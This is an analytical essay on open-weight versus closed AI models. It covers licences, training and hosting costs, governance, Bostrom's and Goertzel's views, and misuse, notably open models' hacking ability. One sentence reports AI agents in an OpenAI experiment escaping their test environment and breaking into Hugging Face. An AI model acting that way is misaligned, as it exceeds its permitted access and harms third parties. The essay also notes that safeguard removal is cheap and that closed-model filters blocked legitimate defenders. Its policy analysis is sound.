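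Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3, the model it released in July, adds conditions for large businesses. A company that sells access to language models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Internal use is exempt, so the ministry could run the model for its own nurses without a separate agreement.

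In practice, the ministry would probably need another company to host Kimi K3. Analysts cited by Outlook Business expect few users to run the model on their own machines, because the computing costs are high. Interconnected, a technology blog, calls the $20 million threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. The licence therefore gives Moonshot influence over the ministry's price and access, even though the ministry has signed nothing with Moonshot. When DeepSeek raised its prices, any other company could still run its MIT-licensed models and charge less, but a large hosting company can do the same with Kimi K3 only on terms Moonshot accepts.

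The condition is new. Under the licence for the previous model, Kimi K2, large businesses only had to display the model's name, as Willison (2026) showed in a July post.

Z.ai, another Chinese developer, takes a narrower approach with GLM-5.3. A company that sells access to models and has more than $10 billion in revenue over 12 months must pass a security review before using GLM-5.3 commercially, and Z.ai decides what the review covers. The Italian technology company noze says in its *GLM-5.3* that the licence works much like the MIT licence for everyone else. Z.ai released a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, under the MIT licence, and within about a week people had downloaded it almost five times as often as the full model.

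Some licences restrict what people may do with a model, and Google's terms for the first three generations of Gemma let the company restrict use remotely. Lambert adds that courts have not tested many of these conditions, so a ministry would be wise to prefer a plain MIT or Apache licence if the models are otherwise similar.

### Why open weights are not open source

An open-weight model can fall short of open source because of its licence or because of what the developer doesn't release. Under the usual definition of open source, from the Open Source Initiative, a licence can't discriminate against particular people or fields of work. Kimi K3's licence fails that test because it treats large hosts differently, and GLM-5.3's fails because it requires some of them to ask permission.

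DeepSeek's MIT licence lets anyone change the model, but that permission is of limited use without the materials that went into the model. Nobody can tell from the weights which texts it learned from or how its developer filtered them. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

Fully open models exist. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the Olmo models with their data and code, and a Swiss public consortium did the same with a national model trained on public supercomputers. Neither Epoch nor Raschka measures how far behind such models are. Olmo 3, the newest on Lambert's list of important fully open models, came out in November 2025, so anyone who insists on full openness may have to accept a model that is a year old.

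With the training data, the ministry could investigate questions that testing can't fully settle, such as whether the model learned from outdated treatment guidelines. A university that also had the code and enough computing power could correct the data and retrain the model, though few ministries would ever try this. Open weights already provide most of what the ministry needs, and full openness is more valuable to the researchers and companies that might build the next model.

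Some people also have good reasons to keep data closed. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The broadcaster's licence leaves control of the recordings with the communities that provided them. A rule requiring developers to publish every model's training data would force such communities to choose between giving up that control and not taking part.

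### Adaptation, privacy and being cut off

The Māori project shows why freedom to adapt a model can matter more than a few months' lead in capability. A closed developer may never find it worthwhile to support a small language, and its customers can't do the work themselves. In East Africa, farmers point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model is small enough to run on the handset. An online service, however capable, needs a connection. Mozilla chose these examples to promote open AI. A closed developer could in principle supply either product, but the people who wanted them didn't have to wait for one to do so.

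Privacy depends on where the model runs. *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better* (Falconer, 2026) says that companies in healthcare, law and finance often can't send data to an outside service, so they run open-weight models on their own systems. Falconer works for Confluent, a software vendor, but the same applies to patients' records anywhere. If a ministry rents the same model from a foreign host, it loses this benefit because the records leave the country, just as they would with a closed model.

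Open weights reduce the risk of being cut off more than any other risk. A ministry that has downloaded a copy of a model keeps it even if the developer goes bankrupt or obeys an order from its government to stop serving the country. But the copy won't improve, and if progress is fast it will soon be far behind. The ministry also can't easily avoid depending on the two leading countries, the United States and China. Village estimates that since 2024 the best models from laboratories elsewhere have arrived about ten months after American models reached the same level.

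A sensible ministry might therefore use a closed model for work where the extra ability matters and keep an open-weight one ready for sensitive records or a sudden loss of service. This would cost more than relying on only one, but much less than rebuilding a clinic system after the supplier has gone.

### Bostrom's 2017 theory of openness

A choice that is good for the ministry may not be good for the world. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom tried to predict the wider effects of openness. He mainly meant publishing source code, algorithms and research ideas as promptly as possible. Today's open-weight releases differ because they let people use a finished model without fully showing how to make a better one.

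In the short run, he expected openness to do good, because giving software away lets more people benefit at little extra cost. This might reduce inequality as long as people have the hardware and skill to use it. In the long run, developers might invest less in research if they couldn't profit from it. But he also saw commercial reasons to be open, such as attracting researchers who want to publish or selling services that go with free software. He left the overall effect on progress uncertain.

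His main worry was the period just before superintelligence. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mostly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front. In a close race, a team that has a working system but needs six more months to make it safe may lose its lead to a less careful team if it takes that time. It may also have to reject a safe design that runs more slowly. The more teams there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

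Bostrom also saw advantages in openness. Outsiders could study the systems and notice dangers the developer had overlooked, and a small group would be less likely to monopolise the benefits. But with many independent holders of advanced AI, it might also be harder to coordinate against shared dangers. He thought that, for someone trying to minimise existential risk, a closer race looked negative overall. People who care mainly about those now alive have more reason to favour openness, because it may bring the benefits sooner. On either view, he supported openness about safety methods and a project's goals.

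Bostrom's short-run prediction has held up well. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights in August 2026. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of AI users, but open models clearly have many users. Bostrom's proviso about hardware and skill has held up too. His concern about investment now looks reasonable, since Moonshot still releases weights but has tightened its licence to get money from the companies that host them.

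The evidence on races is harder to interpret. If open-weight developers are about four months behind, a leader that paused for six months could lose its lead over them, unless its unreleased system was much further ahead. Yet the closed companies are at least as close to one another. In October, Artificial Analysis gave the same score to three closed models, Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Keeping weights secret has not given any of the three companies room to pause. Openness may have helped bring them this close, because most leading laboratories were still publishing their research when Bostrom wrote, but ending open-weight releases now wouldn't end the race.

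Bostrom's most useful point for a funder is that openness a developer can later abandon "cannot serve as a credible commitment to share the fruits" of advanced AI. A lasting commitment to openness could give developers less reason to rush, like the shared prize in Tan's model. Bostrom described OpenAI at the time as having openness built into its brand, but OpenAI's best models are now closed. Meta released the weights of its Llama models for years, then offered Muse Spark only through its own service in April 2026. It has since produced an open-weight version with a revenue threshold like Moonshot's.

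Publishing a model under an MIT licence is irreversible, but it doesn't commit the developer to doing the same with the next one. A funder who supports a project because it is open should therefore ask what the project has promised to do with the system it launches, which will be worth far more than anything it has given away so far. Releasing that system could also do the most harm, so it would be reckless to promise to publish its weights regardless of the safety test results.

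## What an open project needs that a closed one does not

An open project can keep its promise to publish models only if it can afford to keep making them. A closed developer sells access to a model nobody else has, and the income pays for the chips and staff to build the next one. An open project gives that advantage away, so it has to get chips and staff another way. Two fully open projects have published enough about their work to show how: Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, and Apertus, the Swiss public consortium's model.

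### Computing power

Closed developers pay for computing power out of sales and investors' money. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55 per cent of its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) reports that the company plans to spend up to that amount and set up its own data centres.

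Ai2 works on a very different scale. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the main model, which has 32 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). Ai2 had a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100s, specialised chips that train and run AI models. At $2 an hour for each chip, 56 days on that cluster would cost $2.75 million. This figure includes time lost to crashes but not the earlier experiments that produced the training recipe.

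The Swiss consortium had access to Alps, a public supercomputer. It trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 chips at once (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*). The run took about 6 million chip-hours and 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity. At Ai2's rate of $2 per chip-hour, the chip time would cost about $12 million, though the two projects used different chips.

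Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's estimates to put the most expensive training run up to July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4. If it cost $300 million, it was about 110 times as expensive as Olmo 3 and 25 times as expensive as Apertus. The full difference is larger, because a frontier company also pays for a great deal of research between runs. Anthropic's computing bill for the half-year, which includes the cost of serving customers, averages about $49 million a day, so the company spends as much in 80 minutes as Olmo 3's whole run cost.

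An open project might hope to spend less on research by following developers who are further ahead. Epoch AI tested this idea using MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers whose stock-market filings disclose their research spending. If followers need fewer experiments, a larger share of their computing power should go into final training runs. MiniMax fitted this pattern but Z.ai didn't, so it's still unclear whether followers save on research.

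Olmo 3 did well for its price. Ai2 trained the model for another 21 days on 224 chips, which would add about $226,000 at the same rate. The result, Olmo 3.1, scored 78.1 on a mathematics competition, against 70.9 for Qwen 3, an open-weight model of the same size trained on about six times as much text. But on graduate-level science questions, Olmo 3.1 scored 57.5 and Qwen 3 scored 67.3.

Apertus scored far lower in Ai2's comparison, with 0.1 on the mathematics competition and 70.2 on a broad test of knowledge where Olmo 3.1 scored 86.4. But the Swiss team had other aims, and trained Apertus on text in 1,811 languages, with about 40 per cent of the text not in English. A health ministry whose nurses speak Hausa may care more about that than about competition mathematics. Ai2 also tested smaller versions of the two models, before the final stages of training, on two sets of English medical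 exam questions. Apertus scored higher on both, by 51.7 to 48.3 on one and 47.6 to 41.8 on the other.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six fully open models, newer than Olmo 3, that a university in Abu Dhabi released in November. The largest has 375 billion parameters but uses only about 23 billion for each token. Training computation grows roughly with the number of parameters in use multiplied by the number of tokens, so the model's main training stage needed only about a third as much computation as Apertus did. It scored 65.3 on a test of using software tools, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra but well behind the 76.5 reported in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. A modest budget can therefore now produce a useful, fully open model, though not one at the frontier.

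### Data that the project may publish

A fully open project needs data that it is allowed to redistribute as well as train on. It shows its sources to everyone, including people whose work it used and their lawyers. A closed developer can license text, collect it from the web or use its customers' conversations where its terms allow, and outsiders rarely learn which data it used.

The Apertus team used only openly available text. It left out websites that had used a robots.txt file to tell AI crawlers to stay away as of January 2025. It also removed those sites from copies of the web made before their owners objected, and filtered out personal information and toxic material. To keep the model from memorizing whole passages, the team used a training method that ignores some of the tokens in each one. This largely prevented word-for-word recall, even of passages the model had seen 128 times.

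Leaving text out can make a model worse. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), a companion study by Fan and colleagues, found that respecting such refusals barely reduced general knowledge, but that excluding the major publishers hurt performance in biomedicine. That loss would matter to a ministry that wants medical advice. A public funder could help by paying publishers for the right to include their journals.

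Ai2 publishes its training text, along with a larger pool of 9 trillion tokens that other developers can select from. The Abu Dhabi team relied heavily on synthetic data, using about 10 trillion tokens of text that software generated for training. A project can more easily publish text it made itself, although people whose work trained the generating models might still object. The team says others can use the programs it released to regenerate the data for the later stages of training.

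### Staff

Chips and staff were the largest costs of developing GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, at tens of millions of dollars each, according to Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024). A closed company can also pay people in shares that may become very valuable. An open project can't compete on pay, so it borrows people from the institutions that employ them. The Apertus report credits about a hundred people from nine universities and research centres and from a law firm. Their salaries are a cost of the project that isn't included in the price of the chips.

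Open projects also attract people who want to publish, or who have no way into the large laboratories. Lambert, who helped build Olmo, says he wasn't an AI insider when he started and that open models offered him a distinctive career. He also thinks openness helps safety and long-term innovation, and that sharing the benefits of AI widely "feels right". These are good reasons to join a project, but someone with a family may find it harder to keep turning down a much larger salary for years.

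The work needs experienced people. While the Abu Dhabi team was training its largest model, the error rate sometimes jumped suddenly, and 40 times the team went back to a saved copy older than the latest one. At one point the automatic system restarted from the same copy more than forty times, and training got past the problem only after a restart from an older copy. The team published its logs, which a closed company would normally keep to itself, and this saved the next project some of the work of learning to handle these failures.

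### Income without exclusive sales

When anyone may host a model, competition keeps its price close to the cost of running it. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) argues that the price of DeepSeek's model depended on the cost of renting chips rather than on a single seller. Low prices help users but leave the developer little money to train a successor.

Mozilla estimates that open models account for about a third of AI use but only 4 per cent of revenue. If both figures are right, closed models earn about 12 times as much for the same amount of use. A licence like Kimi K3's recovers some of the difference, but a fully open project has to look for grants, donated computing time or a sponsor that makes its money from other products.

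### Hosting

Somebody also has to run the model. A closed developer does this for its customers and includes the cost in its price. With an open model, the ministry has to pay a host or run the machines itself.

Kimi K3 doesn't fit on a server with eight 192-gigabyte accelerators, which has 1.536 terabytes of memory. The cloud company Hyperstack measured the model's files at 1.56 terabytes in *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, stored mostly at 4 bits (half a byte) each, which would come to 1.4 terabytes. The files are larger because the storage format needs extra scaling numbers and the model includes other components. The server also needs memory for the text it is working on.

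Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion parameters for each token, but the next token may need different ones, so the machine has to keep all of the model's parameters ready. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from vLLM, an open-source project that makes software for running models, says that the model "can barely fit" on a server with eight of Nvidia's larger B300 chips. With the previous chip, the B200, it needs at least 16.

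Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 older H100s for $64 an hour, a discounted rate for machines the company can take back when other customers want them. At that rate, a year would cost about $561,000. The system could accept 49 requests at once, but it had room for only about 140,000 tokens in total, or 2,900 per request. Yotta Labs' *Kimi K3 Hardware Requirements* (2026) reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for regular service.

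The table shows what such systems would cost if every accelerator rented for $2 an hour. Newer chips usually cost more, and none of the figures includes staff or a spare system.

| System | Accelerators | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, an older and smaller model | 8 | $140,000 |
| Kimi K3, as Hyperstack ran it | 32 | $561,000 |
| Kimi K3, at the recommended minimum | 64 | $1.1 million |

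Moonshot's own service charged $3 for each million tokens a user sent to Kimi K3 and $15 for each million the model generated. If a nurse's question takes 1,000 tokens and the model generates 2,000, including its reasoning, the question costs 3.3 cents. The ministry would therefore need to handle about 46,500 questions a day, or five from each of 9,300 nurses, before Hyperstack's system became cheaper. The machines would also have to generate nearly 1,100 tokens every second, day and night, although most clinics close in the evening. Yotta Labs, which rents out such hardware, still advises most customers to buy access to Kimi K3 and run only smaller models themselves.

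Large companies and national governments can afford to host Kimi K3. A ministry in a poor country might manage it by sharing the machines with its neighbours, but a single clinic couldn't. A large hospital can run a smaller model. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a Japanese university hospital that runs Kimi K2.6 on one server with eight accelerators. The hospital chose it after comparing three open-weight models on Japanese medical tests, licence terms and other criteria. The model takes up 595 gigabytes, which leaves nearly half the server's memory free, and the system handles up to 16 requests at once.

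Smaller hardware limits the choice of model. In Mozilla's comparison, the best model that fits on one server scores ten points below the top model on a general index, and the best that fits on a single accelerator scores 23 points below it. The smallest of the Abu Dhabi models takes up 2.2 gigabytes and can run on a phone. In practice, many clinics have to choose between a weak model that works without a connection and a strong one that belongs to someone else.

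### Maintenance

Customers of a closed model rarely notice the work that keeps it running. With an open model, this work falls to whoever runs it and to shared software projects such as vLLM. vLLM's developers had to rewrite parts of their system to suit Kimi K3's unusual design, but openness also brought them help. Moonshot published a component that speeds up the model, and they adopted it. When an independent programmer improved the component for older chips, they tested his changes on newer hardware and began adding them within a day. A ministry benefits from such work without paying for it, but can't require anyone to do it.

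A survey that Mozilla ran with the research company SlashData in May 2026 suggests that many organisations get stuck at this stage. The 1,494 respondents were developers adding AI to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79 per cent used open models, 71 per cent used closed ones, and half used both. But only 51 per cent of those using open models had put them into production, meaning regular use by real customers, compared with 63 per cent for closed models.

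The most common complaint about open models was the cost of infrastructure or computing, cited by 27 per cent. Security, privacy or compliance concerns came next at 26 per cent, followed by maintenance at 24 per cent and difficult deployment at 23 per cent. Only 17 per cent complained that the models weren't good enough.

Cost may not explain the 12-point difference, however. Large enterprises can afford more hardware than small businesses, but their production rate for open models is only slightly higher, at 57 per cent compared with 53. For closed models, the rate rises from 54 per cent at small businesses to 73 per cent at large enterprises. Developers who had given up on open models were no more likely to complain of cost than those who still used them, but they were more likely to mention the work of running the models. SlashData concludes that individual organisations can't solve the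 problem by spending more, and that better shared tools would help more than better models.

Large companies may also favour closed models because closed developers often supply the security certificates and health-privacy guarantees that the companies' lawyers ask for, while a free download comes with none. If so, open projects need someone to certify and support their models as much as they need software. The survey is also a poor guide to the places with the longest access lags, since its regional breakdown has no row for Africa.

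### Governance

In a closed company, executives and directors decide what to build and when to release it. An open project has to settle the same questions among institutions that may disagree, and any of them can take the published work and continue alone. This freedom protects users from a bad decision by the original developer. It helps people less if they can't afford to train a model, because they depend on whatever the project decides.

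The Apertus team wrote a Swiss AI Charter to guide how the model handles controversial subjects. It makes sense for a Swiss public project to refer to Swiss values, and publishing the charter lets outsiders criticise it. But speakers of most of the model's 1,811 languages live outside Switzerland. They can retrain a copy if they have the means, but that doesn't give them a vote on the original. A project that claims to serve global interests should give some of its users abroad a formal role in choosing languages and setting release rules.

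### Goertzel's decentralised network

Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who has worked on AGI for decades, thinks neither a company nor a state should run its development. In his view, a company would shape AGI to make money and a government to gain power, whatever their founders intended. He wants it to develop instead on an open network with many contributors and no owner, much as the Internet did. He expects AI that develops by doing varied and useful work for many people to treat humanity better than AI built mainly to sell advertising or fight wars.

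Goertzel helped found SingularityNET in 2017 to build such a network. Developers offer AI services on it, and people pay for them in a digital currency. Services can also pay one another, so a program that summarises medical papers might pay a separate program to translate them. Goertzel hopes that a collection of specialised systems could eventually become more intelligent than any of its parts. In 2024 SingularityNET formed the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, or ASI Alliance, with the companies Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, and the three set out to merge their currencies. Ocean Protocol withdrew in October 2025.

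SingularityNET raised $36 million from its first sale of currency, enough for 13 training runs at Olmo 3's price. It has produced a working marketplace and OpenCog Hyperon, an open-source framework that combines neural networks with logical reasoning. Lambert's October 2026 lists of important open-weight and fully open models include nothing from the alliance. Goertzel could fairly reply that he isn't trying to build another language model and that his approach may take longer to succeed. But people deciding what to fund now have little evidence that it will succeed.

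His proposal also doesn't guarantee everyone a say. If votes depend on how much of the currency a person holds, the richest participants can outvote the rest, and a nurse in Malawi has no more influence over the project than over a private company.

Other groups have made more progress on distributed training, which Goertzel's network would need if it were to train large models itself. Training normally takes place at one site because the chips must constantly exchange results. In the Abu Dhabi cluster, each server could send 3.2 terabits a second, 32,000 times the speed of a 100-megabit Internet connection. DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, has each site train alone for hundreds of steps before sharing its changes. This cut communication by a factor of 500 in DeepMind's tests.

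In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on computers across three continents. In 2026 the Covenant-72B project trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens and let anyone with suitable hardware take part. This model was slightly larger than Apertus but was trained on far less text, so training it took only about a thirteenth as much computation. Training INTELLECT-1 took about a hundredth as much computation as training Apertus.

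This is rapid progress, and it shows that a large model doesn't have to be trained in a single data centre. But contributors still need servers full of expensive chips, because each site has to hold its own copy of the model. When Prime Intellect trained a larger model, INTELLECT-3, in 2025, it used a single cluster of 512 accelerators. For now, distributed training is better suited to universities that want to combine their machines than to people with spare laptops.

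### Who pays if companies stop releasing weights

Companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, and they do it for reasons that may not last. Lambert mentions that a company may want to lower the price of whatever customers need alongside its main product. A chip maker, for example, sells more chips when the models are free. Investors may also support open models to protect other companies they own from high prices. Z.ai and MiniMax have had public shareholders since January 2026, who may eventually ask why the companies give away their most valuable product. Commercial money can pay for a model as large as Kimi K3, but a developer that finds it can earn more from closed models has a strong reason to switch.

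Philanthropy is less exposed to that temptation. Ai2 exists because Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, paid for it, but it now relies on a mixture of funders. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia together pledged it $152 million for open models. That would cover 55 training runs at Olmo 3's price, or about half of a $300 million frontier run. Few donors could pay for a frontier run every year, and a project that depends on one donor can end when the donor loses interest.

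Governments have the most money and can make openness a condition of a grant. Mozilla reports that the European Union, Canada and India are already investing in open AI, and that 47 countries restrict the processing of critical data abroad. Those 47 countries have a practical reason to support models they can run at home. Ten of them could split the cost of a $300 million training run at $30 million each, not including research and staff. They would also have to agree on languages, safety rules and who gets to use the machines, which may be harder than finding the money.

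The right funder depends on what the open project is for. If the project is meant to supply clinics and schools, a government can pay for a model like Apertus every year or two and spend the rest of its budget on hosting and support. If the project is meant to stop one company from having the only superintelligence, it needs hundreds of millions of dollars a year, with funding committed until launch. Guaranteed time on a public supercomputer would make either project more secure, because a project that rents chips by the month has to stop training as soon as a sponsor leaves.

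## Limiting misuse when a model cannot be recalled

Secure funding lets an open project keep publishing models, but the project can't recall a model once it is published. Weights are ordinary files, and after other people have downloaded them, the developer can delete its own copy and ask hosting sites to remove theirs, but it can't find the copies on private machines. A criminal can therefore keep using the model, for the same reason that a health ministry can keep using it if its supplier goes bankrupt.

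A closed developer can limit misuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests, screening requests and answers with separate filters, and banning suspicious accounts. When someone gets round a safeguard, the developer can repair it for all users at once or withdraw the model. Most of these measures run on the developer's servers, so they don't come with the weights. The trained refusals do, but anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model to remove them. In a joint report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost of removing a strong model's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing. A developer deciding whether to publish the weights should therefore judge what the model could do without safeguards.

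Closed developers don't have complete control either. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, a subset of those it banned in that period. It could cut them off, but by then they had collectively used AI for every stage of an attack, from reconnaissance to the final damage.

### How far open models trail in hacking

Researchers have measured hacking better than any other form of misuse. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public comparison of open-weight and closed models' hacking abilities. The paper found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model Z.ai had released in June, performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight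 models released between January and September 2025.

AISI's two kinds of test gave the two ends of that range. In one, models attempted 70 short tasks, each needing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. The easiest would suit a data analyst who knew little about security, and the hardest would usually require someone with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older, at all four levels of difficulty.

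The other kind of test uses a "cyber range", a simulated network that a model must attack from start to finish without help. AISI's main example has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

AISI considers the range result weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks, and because a model may stall when it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the skill for the next step. The ranges also had no active defenders, so a model that does well on them might still fail against a well-guarded bank. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The American testers at CAISI also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to Opus 4.6's (*Assessment of Z.ai's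 GLM-5.2*, 2026).

In October, Epoch AI estimated that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind closed models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that it scored 160 on an index of hacking tests, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models scored 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

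Epoch AI's figure suggests a wider gap than AISI's, but the two organisations measured it differently. AISI compared release dates, while Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model with the frontier in mid-October, about seven weeks after GLM-5.3's weights were due out. By release dates, GLM-5.3 was about five months behind. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points to a similar gap. Moonshot AI's model, whose weights came out in November, matched a closed model from June on three new ranges with stronger defences.

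So the lag in hacking has been fairly steady since the summer, and is close to the four months that Epoch AI found for AI in general. The danger is still growing, because the closed models that open ones follow keep getting better. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced on 1 December that two AI models had solved the hardest range AISI had built, and it told organisations to install security fixes within hours. At a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight model could solve that range by spring or summer 2027.

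Open models also make each attempt cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro. That saving can let attackers try many more targets and defenders with small budgets check many more systems.

### What attackers have done so far

The NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, which it blames on hacking software that is now widely available, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The resellers offer illicit access to models that run on someone else's servers, so an attacker who can't get an account with a closed developer can rent one. Attackers would still have this route if nobody ever published weights again. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up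 to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria use AI, mostly closed models, to plan attacks.

The NCSC adds that attackers have exploited no new kinds of weakness and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. The attacks are also easy to detect, at least for now. This is much more reassuring for a bank with a security team than for a hospital with one technician and computers that no longer receive updates.

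In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. The House committees cite public reports that the attacker's software relied at least partly on a DeepSeek model. The attacker apparently didn't need the strongest open-weight model for hacking, which was GLM-5.3 at the time.

In October 2026, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Claude Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic had kept that model from the public because it was so good at hacking. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had since reached about the same level and that little had visibly changed more than a month after its release. By the end of October, software companies had disclosed a large number of serious flaws. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stands by his view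 but admits he is nervous about it, and concedes that "fine" understates the disruption for anyone who hadn't expected a turbulent period.

His comparison is incomplete because GLM-5.3 arrived about five months after Mythos Preview, and companies had spent those months repairing their software. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the head of the NCSC said the developers of Linux, which runs much of the Internet, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month. The calm after GLM-5.3 may show that the interval worked, but we can't infer from it what would have happened without one.

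### What keeping models closed costs

During an OpenAI experiment, some AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Hugging Face wanted AI to help diagnose the attack, but the closed models' safeguards got in the way and it had to use a Chinese open-weight model instead, according to a CNN story carried by KEYT. Filters meant to stop attackers will often block defenders too, because both ask many of the same questions.

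Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thinks open systems that stop one attack can go on to stop millions. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Both points seem right. An open model helped a company full of AI engineers on the day it needed one, but most hospitals have nobody who could have used it.

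Users can also suddenly lose access to a closed model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic has since released newer versions of both. But a foreign hospital that relied on Fable would have lost it that day because of a decision by a government its patients can't vote for.

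The greater danger of keeping models closed is that it concentrates power. If only one company or state had the best system, it could decide who may use it to defend themselves, and could find the flaws in everyone else's software first. With superintelligence that advantage could become permanent, so keeping models closed can have irreversible results too.

A developer that keeps its weights closed can still publish them next year, but it can't take them back once they are published. This favours waiting when the danger is unclear, as long as someone outside the developer can make it publish or share control later. Otherwise, the developer may keep its advantage.

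### Delay, testing and vetted access

Developers have some options between immediate publication and permanent closure, such as delaying the release of the weights. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would hold the weights back for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

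A developer that delays release could use the time to improve safeguards, which will discourage casual misuse, but a determined attacker will remove them. Giving defenders early use of the model so that they can find and repair flaws would probably help more. Two weeks is very short for that. After the release, Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but hadn't yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An organisation that takes a month to install updates would be exposed even if the browser's makers had fixed the flaws promptly.

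The developer can sell access through its own service while it delays the model's release, so most users needn't wait. The delay affects users who need a private copy, such as a ministry that can't send patients' records abroad.

Another option is to release a model only after it passes safety tests. In a July post published by Anthropic, its head, Dario Amodei, proposes mandatory tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The American government's voluntary system currently reviews closed models but exempts open-weight ones, even though developers can withdraw only the closed ones after release. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies in August they were considering extending the system to open-weight models.

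Someone has to choose the tester and decide in advance which results would stop a release. The tester should also examine the model without its safeguards, because attackers will have that version. If a closed model fails, its developer can add filters and try again, but the developer of an open-weight model has to either withhold the weights or make the model itself less dangerous, perhaps by leaving parts of biology out of the training data. Amodei points out that testing would have to be global to be effective. He thinks China might cooperate against biological weapons because they threaten it as well.

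Under vetted access, a developer gives the strongest version of a model only to people it has checked. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November and described in its announcement as the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. Vetted access depends on the developer keeping the model's weights private, because an approved user who received them could pass them on.

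Whoever runs such a scheme has to define who counts as a legitimate defender, and large institutions meet the definition most easily. ICAEW's *The AI cyber wars are hotting up* reports that OpenAI has given UK banks and other organisations access to a specialist cybersecurity model, and that criminals continue to target schools and healthcare heavily. A bank has lawyers and a security department to handle an application, but a volunteer who maintains a widely used program at weekends may have neither. A freelance researcher in Lagos may find it hard to prove to a company in California that they are a legitimate defender. If a government requires licences for foreign users, vetting could exclude whole countries.

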